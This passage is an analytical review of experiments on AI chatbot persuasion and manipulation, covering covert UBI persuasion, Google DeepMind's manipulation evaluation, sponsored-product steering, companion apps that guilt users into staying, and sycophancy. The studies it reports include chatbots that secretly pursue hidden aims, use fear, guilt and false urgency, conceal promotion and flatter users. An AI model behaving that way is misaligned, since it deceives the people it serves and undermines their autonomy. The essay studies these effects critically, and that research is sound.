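More exposure did not clearly help either. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to raise UBI. The third of people with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 conversations in which the chatbot argued its side, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their attitudes did not shift detectably further. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help, because even if the effect had grown in proportion to the number of conversations, the two thirds would have differed by only about 0.03 SDs, too little for this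 experiment to detect.

### What else differed

The covert arguments were much shorter. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named UBI totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. People who saw the chatbot argue its side saw this in 2.7 conversations on average, so they may have read around 150 such words over eight weeks. That is about two-thirds of the amount in the open conversation, but the effect was only roughly a fifth as large.

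However, word counts don't measure how forceful the arguments were. The covert chatbot made a passing remark in a conversation about something else, and when it opposed UBI, it often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. The open chatbot challenged people directly and could answer their objections.

The covert group also had more time to forget. The open-conversation group answered the questions minutes after the argument, while someone in the covert group might have last read about UBI weeks earlier. Among participants who wrote a message in the seven days before the final survey that gave the chatbot an opening to raise UBI, the covert effect was 0.059 SDs. Among those who did so in the last 24 hours, it was 0.099. Allowing for exposure raises the second figure to 0.14, still about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues warn against a causal reading,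 because participants' own behaviour determined who was in these groups.

Finally, the link between the chatbot and the questions was much more obvious in the open conversation. People rated UBI, argued about it and rated it again in one survey. When asked whether their chatbot was trying to persuade them, they gave ratings 1.55 SDs higher than the control group gave the autumn chatbot. Ratings of the covert chatbot differed from the control group's by only 0.13 SDs.

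Participants who wanted to be polite to the open chatbot, or to give the researchers the result they seemed to want, could easily tell which answer to give. With the covert chatbot, they would have had to remember a passing remark and connect it with a later survey. Politeness therefore probably had almost no effect on the covert estimate, but it may have affected the open one.

### Why the gap is not the size of the reporting bias

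After the adjustment for exposure, about 0.29 SDs of the gap remain, and several things could have contributed to it:

remaining gap = stronger argument + less time to forget + reporting bias

The experiment measured only the total. The reporting bias could be zero if a long, direct argument is far more convincing than a few passing remarks and people had not yet had time to forget it. The bias would account for the whole 0.29 only if a passing remark persuaded people as well as a full argument and neither effect faded. This is unlikely, because other experiments have found that chatbots persuade more when they make more factual claims, and that much of the effect usually disappears within months.

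An earlier experiment gives a rough idea of how much fading might matter. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue that immigrants without legal status should pay the same college fees as other residents of their state. The conversation shifted people's views by 0.363 points on a five-point scale immediately afterwards and by 0.206 points five weeks later, so 57% of the effect remained.

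If the effect of the open conversation about UBI faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.20 SDs in five weeks. That would still be three times the exposure-adjusted covert effect, which suggests that the stronger argument was an important reason for the difference. As with any delayed questionnaire, the drop of 0.16 SDs could be due to forgetting, politeness or both. People may also forget arguments about UBI faster or more slowly than arguments about college fees.

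### Covert persuasion when people discussed the topic

Before the UBI experiment, the researchers ran another on the same platform. In the third week of ordinary use, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a randomly chosen half of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, to leave out the harms unless the user raised them, and to rely on sources that supported its case. For the other half, it gave a balanced account.

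While the instructions were active, people with the one-sided chatbot gave answers that were 0.168 SDs more favourable to social media (interval 0.095 to 0.240). Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101 SDs. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for several more weeks. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it had fallen to 0.03 and was no longer statistically significant.

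A hidden instruction can therefore shift people's attitudes when they discuss the topic for a whole conversation. The effect was more than twice the exposure-adjusted effect for UBI, although the topics differ and the comparison group here read a balanced account rather than nothing about the topic. The difference three weeks later is also hard to attribute to politeness, because the chatbot had stopped promoting social media by then. However, the estimate of that difference is imprecise, with an interval from about 0.02 to 0.18, and the researchers had not preregistered this experiment.

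### Whether survey experiments overstate the political risk

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive chatbots pose to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. A company could instruct its chatbot to raise politics more often or argue harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with the restrained instruction, people in the covert group were slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations on each question.

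This conclusion doesn't depend on anyone giving polite answers. Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps: receiving a message and then accepting it. Survey experiments guarantee the first step and measure the second. To see how difficult the first step is outside a survey, they advertised through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

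A real effect can become tiny at that rate. In their experiment on college fees, support was still about five percentage points higher when they asked again weeks later. If everyone who answered the advertisement shifted that much, the average shift among all who saw it would be

5 × 73 / 8,253 ≈ 0.04 percentage points

This is a generalisation gap of more than a hundredfold.

Other writers make a similar case. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots are persuasive but thinks people's attention is much harder to get. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the survey experiments "easy-mode persuasion". He cites a 2026 US midterm campaign whose chatbots texted voters and got replies from only 1.7%. He also argues that AI persuasion had no visible effect on the election results, but this is weaker evidence because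 many other things influence elections.

Estimates of how often people discuss politics with a chatbot also depend on when researchers measure it. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September were about elections or voting, and only about 0.01% asked how to vote. Velez and colleagues use these figures to argue that opportunities for persuasion are rare. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share about elections or voting rose above 5% on Election Day. Most of these people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help in deciding on lower-profile contests, such as ballot measures. Many voters also have no firm opinion on these contests.

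Survey experiments can still be a sound measure of what happens once a persuasive conversation takes place, which is what matters for a voter who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure or a scam target who has already replied. But their results don't generalize to everyone who uses a chatbot. The field experiment is also limited, because it tested only one topic, UBI, and one cautious instruction. A company could train its model to be more persuasive, but people's opinions on UBI should also be easier to change than their views on more divisive issues.

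### The missing comparison

To find out how much of the 0.36 SDs was reporting bias, researchers would need a group that has one open conversation and answers the UBI questions only weeks later, in a survey that appears unrelated. Giving the control and covert groups the same survey would remove most of the difference between groups in politeness and in how long participants had to forget.

Velez and colleagues had planned to question participants again four weeks after the final survey, but dropped this follow-up because the covert effect was so small. The follow-up would have shown how quickly the effect of the open conversation fades. However, participants would probably have recognised the questions, having already answered them twice.

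The closest evidence comes from the 2026 experiments with debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI persuaders' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). They argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by people telling researchers what they want to hear, but that argument applies only to the 1.9 points that remained.

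A single later survey could rule out a large reporting bias only if the open conversation still had an effect of around 0.3 SDs. Researchers could separate politeness from forgetting by giving a random half of the open-conversation group the unrelated survey the next day, when participants would still remember most of the argument.

| Invented results for one open conversation | Effect in SDs |
|---|---|
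| Asked immediately, in the same survey | 0.36 |
| Asked the next day, in an unrelated survey | 0.28 |
| Asked five weeks later, in an unrelated survey | 0.20 |

With these results, most of the first drop of 0.08 SDs would be due to reporting bias, and the second drop would be mainly due to forgetting. Researchers could then compare the remaining effect of 0.20 SDs with the covert group's result in the same survey, adjusted for exposure, to estimate how much more effective a full argument is than a few passing remarks. With groups as large as those of Velez and colleagues and similar response rates, they could reliably detect a later effect of about 0.07 SDs, but they would need larger groups to measure a drop of 0.08 SDs precisely.

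## Measuring manipulation in investment, health and policy decisions

The basic-income experiment varied whether a chatbot had a hidden aim. Google DeepMind's evaluation of harmful manipulation (Akbulut et al., March 2026) also varied how the chatbot pursued that aim. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

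### Two chatbots and a set of cards

Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three arms of about equal size. In the first, the researchers gave the chatbot a hidden goal, such as getting the person to prefer a risky fund, and told it to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. In the second, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive people or invent facts. In the third, participants turned over cards with short written arguments. The cards were also one-sided. For a policy, all six argued for the same position, and for an investment, three praised one fund and three criticised the other.

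Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after the chat or the cards. The researchers then turned each pair of ratings into a yes or a no. If someone started on the side that the chatbot or cards favoured, or exactly at 50, their belief counted as strengthened when they moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. If they started on the opposite side, it counted as flipped when they crossed the midpoint. The effect of a small polite concession on the result therefore depends on the starting rating. A concession of eight points would flip someone who started at 45 but not someone who started at 20.

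Participants also had two chances to act on their decision.

| Decision | Commitment without money | Commitment with money |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Investment | Ask to speak to a financial adviser | Invest a bonus in the chosen mix of funds |
| Health | Ask to speak to a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

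The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, which participants learned only at the end.

### Working out one result

Akbulut and colleagues report each result as an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who did not. Of those who discussed investments with the chatbot that used tactics, 713 invested their bonus and 431 kept it. Of those who read the cards, 531 invested and 489 kept it. This gives

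odds ratio = (713 / 431) / (531 / 489) ≈ 1.52

with a 95% interval from 1.28 to 1.81. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The figure does not mean that people were 52% more likely to invest. The shares who invested were 62% and 52%, a gap of ten percentage points.

This outcome is a doubtful measure of manipulation. The published definition counts everyone who invested the bonus, including people who rejected the chatbot's advice and chose the other fund. A conversation that only made people surer of their own choice would raise this measure. Investing was also not clearly a bad decision. A bonus of £1 could double, stay the same or fall to 50p, so investing would lose money on average only if a fall was more than twice as likely as a rise. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcomes "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy, because honest arguments could also have produced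 them.

### More tactics, but similar results

Another language model counted the manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to use them, and in 8.8% of replies from the chatbot given only a goal. The table shows how each chatbot compared with the cards.

| Outcome (odds ratio compared with cards) | Told to use tactics | Given only a goal | Significant difference between chatbots |
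|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | | | |
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 | 1.39 | No |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 | 1.83 | No |
| Signed the petition | 1.34 | 1.25 | No |
| Donated | 1.25 | 1.25 | No |
| **Investment** | | | |
| Preference strengthened | 4.76 | 3.53 | Yes |
| Preference flipped | 3.44 | 3.05 | No |
| Asked for an adviser | 1.20 | 1.16 | No |
| Invested the bonus | 1.52 | 1.38 | No |
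| **Health** | | | |
| Preference strengthened | 1.04 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Preference flipped | 1.42 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Asked for an adviser | 1.07 | 1.05 | No |
| Paid for a trial | 1.16 | 1.02 | No |

The chatbots differed significantly on only three of the twelve outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulative tactics does not necessarily make a chatbot more successful, and that evaluators should measure tactics and outcomes separately.

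That conclusion is reasonable, but the results don't show that the tactics had no effect. The chatbot that used them did at least as well as the other one on all twelve outcomes, although these aren't independent tests, because the same people contributed to several. The estimates are also imprecise. In the policy experiments, 40.3% of people signed the petition after talking to the chatbot that used tactics and 38.8% after talking to the other one. The 95% interval for that 1.6-point difference runs from about −2.4 to 5.5, so the tactics could have had no effect or added almost as much as the 6.7 points that separate this chatbot from the cards.

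The two conversations also had more in common than the rates of 30.3% and 8.8% suggest, because those rates refer to single replies. Everyone exchanged at least five messages with the chatbot. If each reply had the same independent chance of containing a tactic, the share of people who met at least one in five replies would be

1 − (1 − 0.303)⁵ ≈ 84% and 1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ ≈ 37%

The true shares are probably lower, because tactics are likely to cluster in certain conversations. Even so, many people in the goal-only arm must have encountered some manipulation, which makes any effect of the tactics harder to detect.

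Some tactics may also backfire. People were less likely to change their beliefs or act when the chatbot had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it had disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. But the researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused these differences. For example, a chatbot may appeal to fear only after people have resisted its other arguments.

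### How the cards shape the results

On one health measure, the goal-only chatbot did worse than the cards, with an odds ratio of 0.73 (interval 0.58 to 0.93). This counts against the idea that people automatically agree with a conversation partner to be polite. If they did, any chatbot should have done better than the cards. But participants also found the health chatbots less knowledgeable and more repetitive than the others, and people may feel little obligation to agree with a boring partner. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics made the model stick closely to the information it had been given.

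The odds ratios also depend on how persuasive the cards were, as the underlying percentages show.

| Share whose preference strengthened | Cards | Goal only | Told to use tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |

Both chatbots strengthened more people's preferences about supplements than about funds, yet their odds ratios were far lower for supplements, mainly because the cards differed. The health cards claimed to contain reviews from a focus group, while the investment cards summarised analysts' views, and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the reviews may have been more convincing. In Google DeepMind's summary of the research, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) reports that the AI was least effective on health topics. That ranking results from the difference in cards for strengthened preferences, but it is better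 supported for flipped preferences, where the chatbots changed the preferences of 41% to 55% of people on health and 62% to 65% on investments.

The researchers used cards to imitate the places where people would otherwise look for information. They presented the policy cards as a summary of search results and modelled the investment cards on the pages of trading websites. Testing whether a chatbot sways people more than the web page it replaces requires this kind of comparison.

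It is much less suitable for finding out whether manipulation caused the difference. Reading a card is a solitary activity, while a chatbot answers questions, supplies further arguments, holds people's attention and gives them someone to be polite to:

chatbot with tactics − cards = tactics + extra information + engagement + social responses

The other experiments on persuasion give good reason to think that extra information matters, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the investment chatbots did well because conversation helped people understand the technical details. If so, an evaluator who attributes the whole difference to manipulation would count some teaching as harm. Comparing the two chatbots avoids most of this problem, since both conversed with people and had the same goal. The comparison is still imperfect because the goal-only chatbot was also instructed not to deceive.

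Akbulut and colleagues list other limits. No one in the experiments could come to real harm, the conversations were in text only, and the chatbots did not use detailed personal information to exploit vulnerable people. Participants in India were more willing than those in the UK and the US to commit themselves on policy and health, although fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. These figures include the people who read cards, so politeness to a chatbot can't be the whole explanation. Given the differences between countries, a signature or a payment may reflect local habits as well as persuasion.

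### Adding a neutral chatbot

Adding an arm with a neutral chatbot, which helps people decide without favouring either option, would make the results much easier to interpret. Akbulut and colleagues wrote instructions for one but used it only in conversations with participants simulated by a language model. Manipulative tactics appeared in 1.9% of its replies in those conversations, compared with 22.3% for the goal-only chatbot and 64.5% for the one told to use them.

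The extra arm could help explain the investment bonus results, where 52% of participants invested after the cards, 60% after the goal-only chatbot and 62% after the chatbot that used tactics. If 59% invested after talking to a neutral chatbot, most of the ten-point gap between the cards and the tactics chatbot would come from having a conversation at all. If only 53% did, most of the gap would come from the chatbot's attempts to steer people.

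The neutral chatbot should differ from the others only in its aim. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is a useful model because it compared a chatbot that affirmed people's views with an impartial one and gave both the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style.

A neutral chatbot still would not control for polite agreement because, like the control chat about dogs, it gives people no position to agree with. Researchers could add a chatbot that presents the arguments on the cards and answers questions about them, but never urges people to accept them. Comparing this chatbot with the cards would show what a conversation partner adds when both start with the same arguments.

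An earlier and much smaller experiment did include a neutral arm. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work. Each problem had one good solution and three harmful ones. Participants rated the four options, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The neutral chatbot was meant to help, a second secretly promoted a harmful option, and a third did the same but also had a list of psychological tactics it could use.

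On financial problems, about 60% of choices in each manipulative arm shifted to a harmful option, compared with 28% or 36% in the neutral arm (the paper gives both figures). On emotional problems, about 42% shifted in the manipulative arms and 13% in the neutral arm. Adding the list of tactics made no clear difference, which agrees with most of Google DeepMind's results. All three arms involved a conversation, so neither engagement nor a general wish to be polite can explain the gap.

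Sabour and colleagues instructed their "neutral" chatbot to act in the user's interest, and 32% of the financial choices in its arm moved to the best option, compared with about 5% in the manipulative arms. The gap between the arms therefore combines the harm done by manipulation with the benefit of good advice. Adding a chatbot that explained all four options without recommending any would let researchers separate the two effects.

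### Replies that keep people from leaving

In the investment and policy experiments, politeness may inflate a measure of something else, but it has a different role in research on AI companions, which are chatbots that companies market as friends or romantic partners. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user says goodbye to one of these chatbots.

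They first had a language model play the user and say goodbye 1,200 times to companions on six popular apps. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used emotional pressure to prolong the conversation. None of the replies on the sixth, a wellness app, did so.

The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4, and then had to send a farewell message. Jessie answered with one of six replies. People could then end the conversation by clicking a button or continue for up to ten minutes. They received a small payment for any extra time, but did not know in advance that they would.

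| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages | Polite answers among people who wrote back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 | Not coded |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 22% |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.6 | 44% |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 55% |
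| Begs the user not to leave | 42 | 0.9 | 54% |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the plain goodbye did. The outcome is how long people stayed, not their opinion of Jessie. If people stayed because not answering would feel rude, their politeness may be how the manipulation works.

To find the motives, De Freitas and colleagues asked all participants how angry, curious, guilty or pleased they had felt just after Jessie's reply, then tested whether these feelings explained the extra engagement. Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed for "one more thing". Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, perhaps because people wrote a quick protest and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

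The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people replied to a manipulative message. They classed 43% of people as polite, 31% as curious and 15% as negative, and some fit more than one category. Three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. One person told Jessie, "You have been more than enough", and another offered to return after eight that evening.

The result for guilt does not rule out a sense of obligation. The guilt questions covered remorse and wanting to apologise, and someone can answer a goodbye out of habit without feeling either. The questionnaire had no items on politeness. Courteous wording is also weak evidence of motive, since people may write kindly even when they are replying for some other reason. In the table, polite answers were most common after the two replies that held people for the shortest time, which suggests that courtesy has a limited effect. Perhaps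 people wrote one kind sentence and then left, whereas curiosity started a new conversation.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. A sense of obligation might grow as people get to know a companion, but this reply depended on curiosity more than the others did. A better test of obligation would vary how long people chat before Jessie begs them to stay.

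The plain goodbye was an imperfect comparison for much the same reason as the cards. It closed the conversation, while several of the other replies asked a question or promised more. People tend to answer a question even when it puts no pressure on them. Comparing the manipulative replies with a friendly question, such as "What are you doing this evening?", would show how much of the extra time came from the manipulation.

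The effect on ordinary users is uncertain. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they wanted or needed to leave. In the three sets of real users' conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, only 12% to 23% contained a farewell, although the share was higher in longer conversations. Companions can also prolong a conversation before anyone tries to leave. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users told interviewers that their companions ended every turn with another question. One woman said of her companion, "Every time I said something, she had something else to ask me."

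### What people feel, what readers see and what people do

Asking participants whether a chatbot manipulated them is far simpler than comparing their behaviour across several arms, but comparisons show that their answers often diverge from their behaviour. Earlier sections gave reasons to distrust these answers, which can change after a financial loss or out of politeness to the chatbot.

| Comparison | What people reported | What people did |
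|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, policy: tactics or goal only | Rated the chatbot 3.5 or 3.7 out of 5 for balance | 40% or 39% signed the petition |
| Sabour and colleagues, finance: tactics or goal only | 29% or 13% mentioned signs of a hidden motive | About 60% of choices became harmful in both arms |
| De Freitas and colleagues: "one more thing" or a plain goodbye | Readers were equally inclined to stop using the app | Stayed for 98 or 16 seconds |

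Participants in Google DeepMind's policy experiments noticed the tactics a little, since the difference in their ratings of balance is too large to be due to chance. But they rated both chatbots equally helpful, at about 4.2 out of 5, although one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the list of tactics doubled people's suspicions without producing more harmful choices. Nobody had asked these participants about hidden motives, so others may have been suspicious without mentioning it.

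People can also be strongly influenced without noticing. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of a set of e-books as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose one using a search engine or a chatbot. People chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time with the chatbot and 22.4% of the time with the search engine, which is close to chance. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to hide its intentions, fewer than 10% of people detected the promotion. Some of the gap between the chatbot and the search engine may come from talking to a helpful assistant. But helpfulness alone would not have led people to the sponsored books, because those were selected at random.

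In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a warning that revealed the chatbot's purpose made people feel more manipulated but halved the chatbot's effect on their opinions. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a different pattern, judging by its title. A regulator who tracked only complaints would misjudge how much each warning reduced the chatbot's influence.

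Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter users even when this is not warranted, is especially hard for users to report because it is pleasant. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 7% of participants' written reflections on a sycophantic chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for a non-sycophantic one. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) asked people how sycophantic their chatbot had been and found no significant difference between a standard chatbot and a personalised one. Objectivity can even lower a chatbot's ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an objective version scored 3.66 for respect, while a highly sycophantic one scored 4.47.

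People who read a transcript without having taken part in the conversation have no relationship with the chatbot to protect. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire for these readers with the help of 877 people. Its eight items cover uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (for example, excessive flattery) and excitement. On average, readers scored chatbots told to be sycophantic about 4 out of 5 for sycophancy, and chatbots told to challenge the user slightly under 3. The difference is very large, but it is between two extremes, and ordinary chatbots would be harder to tell apart.

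Readers trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more. Both qualities raise the sycophancy score, so a chatbot could score higher overall without seeming less trustworthy. The scale describes how a chatbot comes across to an observer. Rehani and colleagues did not test whether a high score predicts how much the chatbot influences the person talking to it.

Readers also disagree about what counts as manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to count tactics, and on clear examples it matched university experts about 95% of the time. On borderline replies, it matched ordinary people only 57% of the time. Experts agreed only slightly with the model on such replies, and agreed with ordinary people no more than expected by chance. The figures of 30.3% and 8.8% therefore depend on how the model classified borderline replies, although these could not easily explain such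 a large difference.

Even a reliable count of tactics may be a poor guide to their effect. *The Hidden Puppet Master* used nine automated measures from earlier research to score the conversations of 1,035 people who had asked a chatbot for everyday advice. Most of them had talked to a chatbot with a hidden aim. Eight of the measures had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

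Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the change in belief directly, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. But the researchers also gave the models each person's first rating, which limits how far the next one can rise or fall, so part of the models' success may have come from that rating and not from the conversation. Comparing the models with a simple formula that uses only the first rating would show whether it did.

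De Freitas and colleagues also showed 1,137 outside readers a short exchange that ended with one of Jessie's replies. Readers considered all five of the pressuring replies more manipulative than a plain one. On a 100-point scale, their inclination to stop using the app was 46 after the plain reply, 74 after Jessie grabbed the user's arm, and 43 after the promise of "one more thing". The tactic that held people longest, the promise, did not significantly increase readers' inclination to quit, so a company that monitored only complaints would have no reason to remove it.

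These readers judged two lines of text, while the people who stayed had just spent 15 minutes with Jessie. Researchers could test whether the conversation changes people's judgement by asking participants to rate how manipulative their own chat was, then asking outside readers the same questions about the full transcript. If the readers consistently saw more manipulation, it could be because the participants liked the chatbot or were being polite to it. The participants might also know something the readers don't, such as whether the chatbot's advice suited their circumstances.
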